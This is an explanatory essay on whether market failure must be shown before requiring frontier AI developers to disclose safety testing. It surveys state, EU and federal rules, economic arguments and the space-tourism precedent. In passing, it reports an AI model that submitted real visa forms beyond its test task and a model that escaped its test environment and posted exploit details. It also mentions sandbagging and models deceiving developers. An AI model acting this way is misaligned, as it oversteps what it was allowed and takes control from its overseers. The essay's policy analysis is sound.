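# Must regulators show a market failure before requiring AI developers to disclose safety testing?

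## What is tested, what is published, and what counts as a market failure

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they usually run safety tests to check whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a pathogen, and whether the safeguards against such use hold. For years, each company decided how much to tell outsiders about this testing. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their results. New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois and the European Union have rules of their own. A rule of this kind is called a disclosure mandate because it legally requires a company to give information to the public or an authority, but not to change its product.

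Critics of these mandates hold that officials should first show a market failure, meaning a situation in which voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that, with its safeguards off, it answers laboratory troubleshooting questions about as well as a working virologist. With the safeguards on, a persistent tester still gets a usable answer in a few of every hundred attempts. Under California law, the company must publish a summary of that assessment by the day it releases the model, if its revenue is large enough. A critic argues that legislators should first show that leaving this choice to the company fails, since customers who care about the safeguards can ask about them and a developer with good results has a reason to share them. A defender of the law answers that any evidence of failure is on the company's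 own servers, so officials cannot measure what firms are withholding until the firms disclose it.

### What the tests produce

Capability tests give the model tasks that stand in for the harm. For cyberattack, testers set up a deliberately vulnerable network and record how often the model gets in. For biology, they ask the model expert-level questions, or they compare how far one group of volunteers gets on a task with the model and another gets with only a search engine. The scores depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the fiftieth, or with better tools, or once the developer has removed its training to refuse. A reader who does not know the test settings therefore cannot tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the tester gave up early.

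In safeguard tests, testers act as attackers. They try to persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, or to get requests past its filters, and they record how often they succeed and how long it takes. These results go out of date faster than capability scores because developers keep adjusting the filters and attackers keep finding new tricks.

Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR also test some frontier models under agreements with the developers, often before release. The developer decides how much time the testers have and which version of the model they test.

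An outsider without such an agreement can repeat very little of this testing. Paying customers get the model with its filters on, and the terms of service commonly forbid trying to bypass them. The test questions are often secret too, because published questions leak into the training data of later models and a good set of questions on pathogens is itself hazardous. Even a well-funded laboratory that rebuilt the test from scratch would have to wait for the model's release to run it, and by then the decision the test was supposed to inform has been made. Models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) are an exception, since anyone with enough hardware can download and test them.

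### Testing, publishing, reporting and being audited

People who argue about "mandatory safety testing disclosure" often run together four duties that differ in cost and in who benefits.

A duty to test makes a company produce information that might otherwise not exist. New York imposes this duty only indirectly. The RAISE Act, in the text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability, how it assesses models against them and what it does about the results.

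A duty to publish applies to results the company already has. In New York, a large developer need only publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include the summary in a system card, the long technical document that developers already issue with new models. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years.

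Under confidential reporting, developers give information only to an authority. Large developers will send New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. These reports will be exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2028. A hospital therefore cannot use this reporting to choose between two models.

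Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to let in an outside auditor to check their claims. According to National Law Review, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and judges whether it substantially complies with the Illinois act. This is narrower than rerunning the tests, so a company could pass the audit with weak tests that it carried out faithfully.

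An argument against one of these duties may not apply to the others. For example, the belief that buyers can look after themselves is an argument against compulsory publication, but hardly against confidential incident reports.

### The laws in force and on the way

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives its main terms. New York's act is nearly the same but has shorter deadlines. The EU imposes its duties through its AI Act.

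| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Above a computing threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
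| Public summary of test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the Act itself |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

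The New York fines are those that Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave when she signed the original bill in December 2025.

The computing threshold determines which companies count as frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license or build on someone else's model. The revenue threshold determines which frontier developers must disclose anything about testing. In New York, a developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a transparency report, but the report only has to include things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges this gap in its findings, which warn that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic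 risk and that this may call for further legislation.

New York's bill also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers therefore don't have to publish test results on bias, bad medical advice or small-scale fraud.

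The American fines are small relative to the size of the companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the market leaders. But fines for multiple violations can add up, and a false statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. Being found to have made one probably matters more to a company with a reputation to protect than the fine does.

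The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Most of the resulting information goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, a developer sends the Office a detailed report on each model and publishes a shortened version only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. Customers may therefore know much less about a model than the regulator does.

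California may soon go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require independent auditors to test models. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Legislators could introduce these proposals as bills starting December 7.

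### Washington: an accord, a task force and unpassed bills

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. In late September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI), which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz) lists four commitments, none of which is to publish test results: internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. In early December the signatories met officials and agreed on dates. According to the White House, as reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will hire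 external auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is now the body most likely to propose a federal reporting duty. It has 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk counts from the task force's creation, which gives a deadline of February 1, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which gives February 12. The work may also run past the deadline under the charter's terms, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

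An incident during testing of an Anthropic model shaped the task force's first weeks. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is designing the process. MeriTalk reported that Clayton used the case to explain why the group is considering mandatory reporting. No statute currently backs the requirement, and the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

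The state laws would not clearly have covered the episode either. New York's four definitions of a critical safety incident involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises such a risk. The twenty unfinished visa forms do not meet any of these definitions.

The bill in Congress closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reporting, independent auditing and continuing safety assessments among its requirements, and says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, the bill would also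 have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of November 19 reverses much of that, and stricter state laws would now survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without him once Democrats control both chambers in January. President Trump might not sign the bill, since in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

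Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from the industry. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that included mandatory risk assessments before training, independent testing, and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Four ways a market can fail

Economists usually sort market failures into four kinds. Every market has imperfect outcomes, so an outcome counts as a failure only if some feasible alternative would do better after its own costs are counted.

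Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something about quality or risk that the other does not. The developer in the opening example knows how often its biology filter fails, but a university buying access for its laboratories does not. If buyers cannot tell a reliable filter from an unreliable one, they will pay the same for both, and the company that spent more on the reliable one cannot earn the money back. George Akerlof described this problem in the used car market in 1970. Unlike the sellers in his case, a developer that tests little may not know the quality of its own product.

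An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a customer uses a model to break into a water utility. The utility was not part of the sale and had no chance to ask about test results. Even if the buyer and seller were fully informed about the model's cyber scores, they could still agree to a sale that leaves the utility's customers worse off. The visa applications are a harmless example of an externality, since the State Department was not a party to Anthropic's test.

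A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. An effective method for detecting when a model deliberately underperforms on a test is close to a public good once it is published, because every developer can use it, including rivals of the firm that paid for the research. That firm captures only part of the value, so firms left to themselves will probably do too little of this research or keep the results secret.

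The market for outside evaluations may suffer from market power, which is the ability of a buyer or seller to set terms because the other side has few alternatives. Only a handful of companies have frontier models to evaluate, and an evaluator who annoys one of them can lose access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. This is testimony from one interested party, but it is consistent with what economists would expect when there are few buyers, and it provides an economic reason for the Newsom panel's idea of state-assigned auditors.

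New York's legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but asserted that "not all developers" provide information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public. This comes closest to a claim of information asymmetry. In a separate finding, they justified incident reports by the need to warn authorities of threats to public safety, which is an argument from externalities. They did not use either term, and neither finding identifies a developer that fell short or estimates the harm from the missing information.

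## The argument that a market failure must be proved first

Critics of disclosure mandates object that legislators, in findings like New York's, assert a problem without showing that it exists. They make this case at length in two submissions to the federal government. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart replied in *Public Interest Comment* that markets already provide most of this accountability and that a market failure is a "necessary but insufficient" condition for government to intervene. In 2025 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, told the White House science office that regulation should correct "demonstrated market failures", and only when the benefits exceed the costs.

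Put together, the two texts make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Markets, backed by general law, already hold developers to account.
2. Regulation is costly and hard to reverse.
3. Waiting preserves the option of writing a better rule later.
4. Rules aimed at unproved problems tend to miss, and large incumbents can turn them to their own advantage.
5. Officials should therefore prove a market failure before they regulate.

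Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish how much proof is enough. They are reasons to fear a mistaken rule, so they support asking for more proof when a mistake would do more harm.

### Three standards of showing

A rule that officials must show a market failure could set any of three standards. The lowest is a plausible mechanism for the failure, such as the one described earlier, in which buyers can't judge how reliable biology filters are. A higher standard is evidence that the failure occurs, such as internal records showing that a developer hid a bad result from customers who would have gone elsewhere. The highest is a measurement of the failure's size, such as an estimate of the yearly losses that better-informed customers would have avoided.

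Chilson and Rinehart reject the lowest standard, writing that "it is not enough to hypothesize a potential issue". They ask officials to show the "existence or likely existence" of the failure. This is the middle standard or slightly less, because good grounds for thinking the failure probable would be enough. They also allow new AI-specific law on the basis of a forecast, where existing law doesn't cover something that "will clearly become" a problematic use. They don't ask officials to measure the failure, but they do ask that benefits outweigh costs, so officials would still need at least a rough idea of its size.

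ICLE's word, "demonstrated", sounds stricter, but its comments don't define the term. In its reply to the NTIA, ICLE had asked officials to look for "tangible harms" and real-world impacts instead of reasoning from thought experiments. This fits the middle standard, with a preference for evidence of harm that has already happened.

Other critics don't clearly require proof of a market failure. Thierer, in *Comments of the R Street Institute* (2023), sets no threshold of proof. He wants officials to check first what existing agencies and courts can do, and to encourage audits without compelling them. He also warns that most of the values such audits are supposed to check can't easily be measured, so it would be odd for him to insist on a measured market failure. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would reserve rules for harms that are "certain or highly likely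 to be catastrophic or irreversible". Her standard concerns harm rather than the market, and a forecast can meet it only if made with high confidence. New York's "foreseeable and material risk" would probably not meet it. However, she was mainly objecting to a different kind of rule, one requiring labels that tell consumers a spellchecker or search engine uses AI.

On the American right, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute rejects the demand that regulators prove a market failure first. In his Washington Examiner essay *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026), he argues that firms maximising profit won't reliably protect transparency or privacy, and calls for targeted rules. He supports this explanation of how the market fails with incidents, including one in which Anthropic's Mythos model escaped its test environment and then posted details of its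 exploit on public websites. The escape is evidence of a dangerous capability, but weak evidence of a market failure in disclosure, since Thayer learned about it from Anthropic's own system card.

None of these critics asks for a measurement of the market failure. Anyone who opposes a disclosure mandate because nobody has quantified the problem is applying a stricter standard than the one in the main texts on that side.

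### Markets and the law already in place

Chilson and Rinehart describe markets as the primary source of accountability. Customers can leave, reputations can suffer, investors can react, and companies that want trust have a reason to pay for audits and certificates. They cite a burst of new firms offering AI certification as a sign that people will try to fill a gap in the market. The large developers' voluntary safety frameworks, which New York's legislators acknowledged, also fit this account.

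General law supplements market pressure on developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which it defines to include material omissions that would mislead a reasonable consumer. ICLE cites the FTC's order against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without having tested whether its AI could do legal work. A developer that advertised an untested biology filter could presumably face a similar order.

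Chilson and Rinehart accept, however, that information asymmetry and externalities can make this system fail. They add in a note that developers of language models may not fully understand their own products. They argue that such failures are often temporary because entrepreneurs profit by fixing them. That is plausible for certifying a hiring tool that a customer already runs, but less so for frontier models, because a certifier can test their safeguards only with the developer's permission and on the developer's terms.

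They also dismiss market power in a footnote because, they say, there was no evidence of even concentrated power in AI in 2023. Thayer, writing three years later, argues that a small number of companies control the most advanced models and the computing infrastructure needed to compete with them. If he is right, the threat of losing customers is weaker than the first premise requires. The FTC's powers don't fully make up for this, since the FTC has much less basis for acting against a company that says nothing specific about a filter than it had against DoNotPay.

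### What waiting buys

The second and third premises are linked because waiting is valuable only if acting is hard to undo. ICLE takes this idea from a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. When an act is irreversible and its results are uncertain, acting now removes the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

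Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule would cost firms $10 million they could never recover, and that there is an even chance the failure it addresses is serious. If the failure is serious, the rule brings $30 million in benefits, and otherwise it brings none. Passing the rule today has an expected net value of $5 million (half of 30, minus 10). Now suppose legislators wait a year and learn whether the failure is serious. If it is, they pass the rule, which has a net value of $16 million because the delay loses $4 million in benefits (26 minus 10). If it isn't, they pass nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected net value of $8 million (half of 16).

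This result depends on two assumptions. If legislators learn nothing during the year, they face the same even odds with less to gain, and waiting is worth only $3 million. If they learn just as much but can repeal a useless rule after firms have spent only $2 million on it, passing the rule at once is worth $9 million, more than waiting is worth.

If officials wait for proof of a market failure, they will learn only about accidents that become public and whatever AI companies choose to publish. They will not learn about a safeguard that failed in testing and hasn't yet been exploited. ICLE recommends gathering data during the wait through pilot programmes, waivers and conditional approvals, but these tools work where a rule already forbids something. A carmaker that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel must ask for an exemption, and the agency can ask for data in return. A frontier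 developer generally needs no one's permission to release a model in the United States, so officials have nothing to offer in exchange for data. If the feared event is an attack that kills fifty people, waiting for it to happen also means that officials learn from it only after those deaths.

The claim that rules are hard to reverse is stronger. ICLE quotes Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who observe that customers abandon a bad product while a bad regulation keeps the force of law. But ICLE also proposes giving every new AI rule an expiry date or a compulsory review. A disclosure mandate with such a clause would be more like the easily repealed rule in the example. Repeal still wouldn't make a trade secret or a method of attack secret again once a company had revealed it. New York partly addresses this problem by letting companies redact such details.

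Thayer argues that waiting can be irreversible too. He blames delay in regulating social media for entrenched market power and harms that are now nearly permanent. Arrow and Fisher wrote about preserving natural environments, where development is the act that can't be undone. By the same reasoning, a legislator might want more information before a developer releases model weights that nobody can take back. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to undo, and for most disclosure rules that isn't obviously waiting.

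The largest cost figure ICLE cites is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate supports having one national rule. But because privacy laws apply to businesses across the economy and the frontier laws cover only a handful of developers, it is a poor guide to the cost of summarising tests that a company has already run.

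### Rules that miss, and companies that benefit

Chilson and Rinehart use Facebook's housing advertisements to illustrate the danger of acting on an unproved problem. Facebook let advertisers choose audiences using categories that tracked race and other protected traits. Its parent company, Meta, dropped one targeting tool and removed thousands of categories under pressure from the Justice Department. According to Chilson and Rinehart, nobody had formally established that the tool had a discriminatory effect. Researchers who studied the changes found that removing demographic information from such a system can leave its results biased. ICLE calls rules like this "targeting errors" because they can forbid harmless uses while missing harmful ones.

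The example supports the critics, because a study beforehand might have led to a better remedy. It also shows why such studies are hard to do, since Facebook held the fullest data on who saw which advertisement. Requiring Facebook to report that data first would have cost less than redesigning the tool, and would have reduced the risk of a targeting error in the redesign.

The other half of the premise is that regulation can favor incumbents. ICLE's 2023 comments give the example of a rule that costs each company $1 million a year. A large firm can spread that cost over many sales, but a newcomer can't, so the large firm may gain more from reduced competition than it spends on compliance. ICLE was discussing OpenAI's support for a central regulator, and it stressed that the effect doesn't depend on the company's motives. The same suspicion could apply to the legislation that Anthropic's chief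 executive proposed in November 2026.

The revenue threshold in the state laws partly answers this objection, since it spares smaller companies most of the burden. Thierer quotes a European Commission estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 initially and then $71,400 a year. Those sums could matter to a start-up but would hardly matter to a company with $500 million in revenue. However, legislators may lower the threshold later, and California's findings raise the possibility of further laws for smaller developers.

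Proving a market failure wouldn't remove the risk of regulatory capture. Incumbents can bend a rule to their advantage whether the failure it addresses is well documented or only a guess. The risk of capture is a reason to write exemptions carefully and review them often, but only a weak reason to require proof first.

### Spaceflight, ICLE's own precedent

ICLE cites a law on space tourism as an example of successful waiting, and enough time has passed to check the result. In the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress in effect wrote the middle standard of showing into law. For eight years, the Department of Transportation could restrict a design feature or operating practice to protect people on board commercial spacecraft only if that feature or practice had already caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial flight, or had contributed to an event with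 a high risk of causing one. The department had to describe the incident behind each rule.

It did not apply that standard to disclosure. Operators had to tell each passenger in writing about the risks of the flight, including the safety record of that type of vehicle. Before taking any money, they had to say that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe, and the passenger had to consent in writing. These requirements applied even if no accident had happened. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes informed consent as an approach taken instead of safety rules to protect the people on board.

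Congress also left intact the department's power to protect the general public. Flights with people on board still needed a licence or permit, and the department could write rules to protect people and property on the ground without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

The learning took much longer than planned. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress extended it because there had been too few flights to base rules on, according to SpaceNews. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees these flights, still found the industry unready for stricter regulation (King, 2020, *The Future of Space Tourism*). By September 2023 the FAA had told Congress that both it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress nevertheless extended the bar again, to January 1, 2028, by which time a wait planned to last eight years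 will have lasted twenty-three.

ICLE claims that the FAA now has enough flight data to write standards based on evidence. The FAA's 2023 statement gives this some support. But although operators had learned a good deal about their vehicles in eighteen years of forbearance, independent reviewers working under a mandate from Congress could see little of it. For their report, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in industry, government and standards bodies during 2022. They could not directly assess any company's safety practices because the companies treated the information as proprietary. The same obstacle affected many of the measures by which the FAA had hoped to judge the industry's readiness. Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the bar expire and named data-sharing as a possible subject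 for regulation.

Supporters of the 2004 approach also have evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that no passenger or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight by May 2025, although a test flight in 2014 killed a crew member. With so few flights, this record is encouraging but weak evidence about the underlying risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* notes that an FAA rulemaking committee concluded in April 2025 that existing arrangements suited an industry which "remains in an early development phase".

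The disclosure duty also had limits. Two researchers who worked on the 2023 review, quoted in Inside Outer Space's *report flags safety of commercial space travel*, warned that passengers and the public "may not have sufficient information" to judge the safety of these flights. Passengers received a warning and the vehicle's record, which is short for a new vehicle. Operators did not have to disclose the engineering tests that an expert could use to judge whether the next flight was likely to fail. The 2004 act therefore resembles a requirement for AI developers to report past incidents more than a requirement to publish test results.

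### How far the argument reaches disclosure

Chilson and Rinehart clearly mean their argument to cover disclosure. They worry that extensive disclosure requirements will make a company spend money it could have used to improve its product, and they cite experiments in which simpler privacy notices barely changed what people understood or did.

ICLE's position is less settled. In its 2025 comments, it says that disclosures, safety protocols and audits have "little correlation to safety", but cites no study for this. It also praises the space act, which makes disclosures compulsory, and quotes in a footnote its own earlier call for federal "minimum transparency standards". In 2023 ICLE suggested that officials who want insight into AI should look at the development process and the guidelines developers follow, which is close to what the state laws now make companies publish. ICLE may prefer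 one light federal disclosure rule to many state ones. It asks Congress to override state laws on how developers test and validate models, and depending on the drafting, such a statute could also override the state duty to publish results.

The four premises don't apply equally well to a disclosure rule. If markets hold developers to account, that is as much a reason to oppose compulsory publication as to oppose a design standard. The premise about cost is much weaker when a company doesn't have to change its product. The premise about waiting can even support disclosure, because officials who want to learn before they regulate need information. Developers hold the records, so a strict market-failure requirement would leave officials to rely on leaks, lawsuits and accidents.

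A critic could reasonably reply that officials could collect the evidence confidentially and decide later whether to publish it, and that the FTC already has the power to order companies to file special reports. But such an order is itself a disclosure mandate, so a critic who accepts it has accepted that a plausible mechanism is enough to justify at least one form of compulsory disclosure. The critic then disagrees with defenders of the state laws about who should see the results and whether the duty should be permanent.

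Even people who want to keep the FAA out of spacecraft design accept this kind of bargain. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asks Congress to prolong the bar by at least eight years and to keep informed consent indefinitely. The bargain works because the passenger reads the warning, signs and bears the risk. Congress never asked people living under the flight path to accept the same terms, and the catastrophes in New York's definition would mostly strike people who, like them, had not agreed to the risk.

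## What administrative law asks of agencies and legislatures

Whether officials must show a market failure depends on who is making the rule. Chilson and Rinehart, like ICLE, sent their comments to offices of the US executive branch, where agencies have worked under a loose form of this requirement since 1993. California, New York and Illinois made their disclosure rules by statute, and legislatures face no comparable requirement.

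### Executive Order 12866

Under the opening section of President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866, federal agencies should issue only rules that the law requires, that they need in order to interpret the law, or that are "made necessary by compelling public need" (Regulation Writers, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*). The order gives "material failures of private markets" as an example of such a need, so an agency may rely on another kind. An agency doesn't have to show a compelling need at all if a statute orders it to write the rule.

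The order's first principle requires an agency to identify the problem it intends to address and assess how significant it is. The agency has to name failures of private markets only "where applicable" (quoted in the Mercatus Center's *Ten Principles for Better Regulation*). Under later principles, it must consider alternatives, including giving the public information, and may adopt a rule only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. It must count costs and benefits even when they are hard to quantify. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register 2011), which supplements Clinton's, lists disclosure requirements among the flexible approaches that agencies should consider.

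President George W. Bush tightened the first principle in January 2007 with an amendment requiring agencies to identify in writing the specific market failure "or other specific problem" that called for a rule. President Obama revoked the amendment two years later. It was probably the closest the executive branch has come to what the critics want, but it still let an agency name a problem that wasn't a market failure.

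The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, asks for a little more. It says an agency's analysis should at minimum include evidence of a "significant, systemic market failure or other problem". Its *Ten Principles* adds that the problem should be widespread, since anecdotes of bad behaviour are a poor basis for a rule. This advice is sensible for a rule on thousands of restaurants but harder to apply to frontier developers, because there are so few of them that one company's concealed test result could affect a large share of users.

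The White House enforces the order through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA can send a rule back if it finds the analysis weak. A company can't sue to enforce the order, because its section on judicial review says it creates no rights against the government. Under other laws, a court may still strike down a rule for poor reasoning, and the agency's analysis is often the best evidence of its reasoning.

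The order requires the most analysis for rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. A disclosure rule covering ten developers would reach that threshold on costs alone if they spent an average of $10 million each per year. OIRA can also treat a smaller rule as significant, for example because it raises novel policy issues. The agency must then explain the need for the rule and assess its costs and benefits, but it doesn't have to provide the full quantified comparison of alternatives.

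### What Circular A-4 says about information

OMB's Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should carry out this analysis. The Biden administration completed a revision in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, according to Robinson, who studies benefit-cost analysis at Harvard. The executive order of January 31, 2025 that restored the September 2003 version also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. This requirement is a serious obstacle to a federal disclosure rule, however well an agency documents the market failure.

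Under the 2003 circular, an agency that wants to correct a significant market failure should describe it in words and, where feasible, in numbers. The circular lists externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information as the main types. It also allows other reasons for a rule, such as protecting privacy or removing unfairness, if the agency shows a compelling social purpose and a good chance of success.

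For information problems, the circular explicitly rejects the lowest of the three standards, so an agency must show more than that information might be incomplete or asymmetric. Because information costs money to produce and spread, a market may supply enough of it without supplying all of it. Sellers advertise their products' strengths, and buyers can rely on warranties or third-party reviews.

Suppose the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to publish how often their biology filters fail. Under the middle standard, which is close to what Chilson and Rinehart ask for, the department would have to show more than that developers know the failure rate and customers don't. It would have to examine what developers already publish in system cards, what outside testers such as METR report, and whether a large customer could get the figure by asking. If it found that system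 cards gave failure rates without the test settings needed to interpret them, it would have evidence that the information was inadequate. It would have to estimate how much money customers lose as a result only if such an estimate was feasible.

Once an agency has shown an information problem, the circular says that "informational remedies will often be preferred" to stronger ones such as product standards or bans, because they leave buyers more choice. It sets a demanding burden of proof for uniform quality standards where telling buyers about the hazard would be enough. Critics who quote the circular's scepticism about information problems should also accept that it treats a disclosure mandate as one of the milder responses.

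But the agency must still account for a rule's drawbacks, and the circular warns that some are easy to overlook. A mandatory disclosure can crowd out more useful information, and readers may ignore or misread it. Companies may also invest too much in whatever the rule makes visible. A developer that had to publish its score on one biology test might tune its filter to that test and neglect attacks the test leaves out. If the agency can't tell which option is best, it should consider the least intrusive one that would work. The circular suggests that the government could set up a voluntary standard test, because firms with good scores would have a reason to publicise them.

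The circular gives no similar warning about externalities that are merely possible. An agency could therefore find it easier to show a market failure if it justified a disclosure rule by the harm that models may do to outsiders, but it would then have to explain why publishing test results reduces that harm. The federal environmental regulator observes in its guidelines for economists that the type of market failure often suggests the most appropriate remedy (EPA 2010). Publishing test results is an obvious remedy when buyers are uninformed. If a model damages a water utility that never bought it, the obvious remedies are better safeguards or liability for the damage, and publication helps only if someone uses the information to bring these about.

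When benefits matter but are hard to measure, agencies can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs.

### Independent agencies and the SEC

Until 2025, the White House did not review the rules of independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). By tradition and statute, a president could fire their leaders only for cause, and Clinton's order exempted them from review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215, of February 18, 2025, changed the definition of "agency" to include them. They must now send significant rules to OIRA before publication. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

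The SEC, which writes disclosure rules for listed companies, must consider the economic effects of its rules, and companies can enforce that duty in court. Since 1996, whenever it has to judge whether a rule is in the public interest, it must consider efficiency, competition and capital formation (companies' ability to raise money) as well as the protection of investors. The securities laws also forbid it to burden competition more than their purposes require. No provision requires the SEC to prove a market failure or carry out a formal cost-benefit analysis, but the courts have taken its duty to consider economic effects seriously.

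In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a rule on elections to company boards. The rule would have let shareholders who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years put their own candidates in the materials a company sends to voters. The SEC expected the competition to improve boards and shareholder value. Business groups replied that boards would spend heavily to defeat the challengers, and one comment listed earlier contests that cost from $800,000 at small companies to $14 million at large ones.

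The SEC suggested that directors might choose not to fight, but the court found no evidence for this. The SEC had neither estimated the costs of such campaigns nor explained why it couldn't. It had also relied on thin evidence that dissident directors improve a company's performance, while discounting studies that found the opposite. It had not properly answered the concern that unions and public pension funds might use the threat of a contest to win concessions for themselves. The court concluded that the rule was arbitrary because the SEC had not adequately assessed its economic effects. It did not require the SEC to show that the market for directors had failed.

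The SEC's economists and lawyers responded in March 2012 with guidance for staff who write rules. It has four elements: a statement of why the rule is needed, a baseline describing the world without the rule, the reasonable alternatives, and an evaluation of costs and benefits, in numbers where possible. The need can come from a market failure or an order from Congress. When staff can't quantify an effect, they should explain why and discuss the effect in words.

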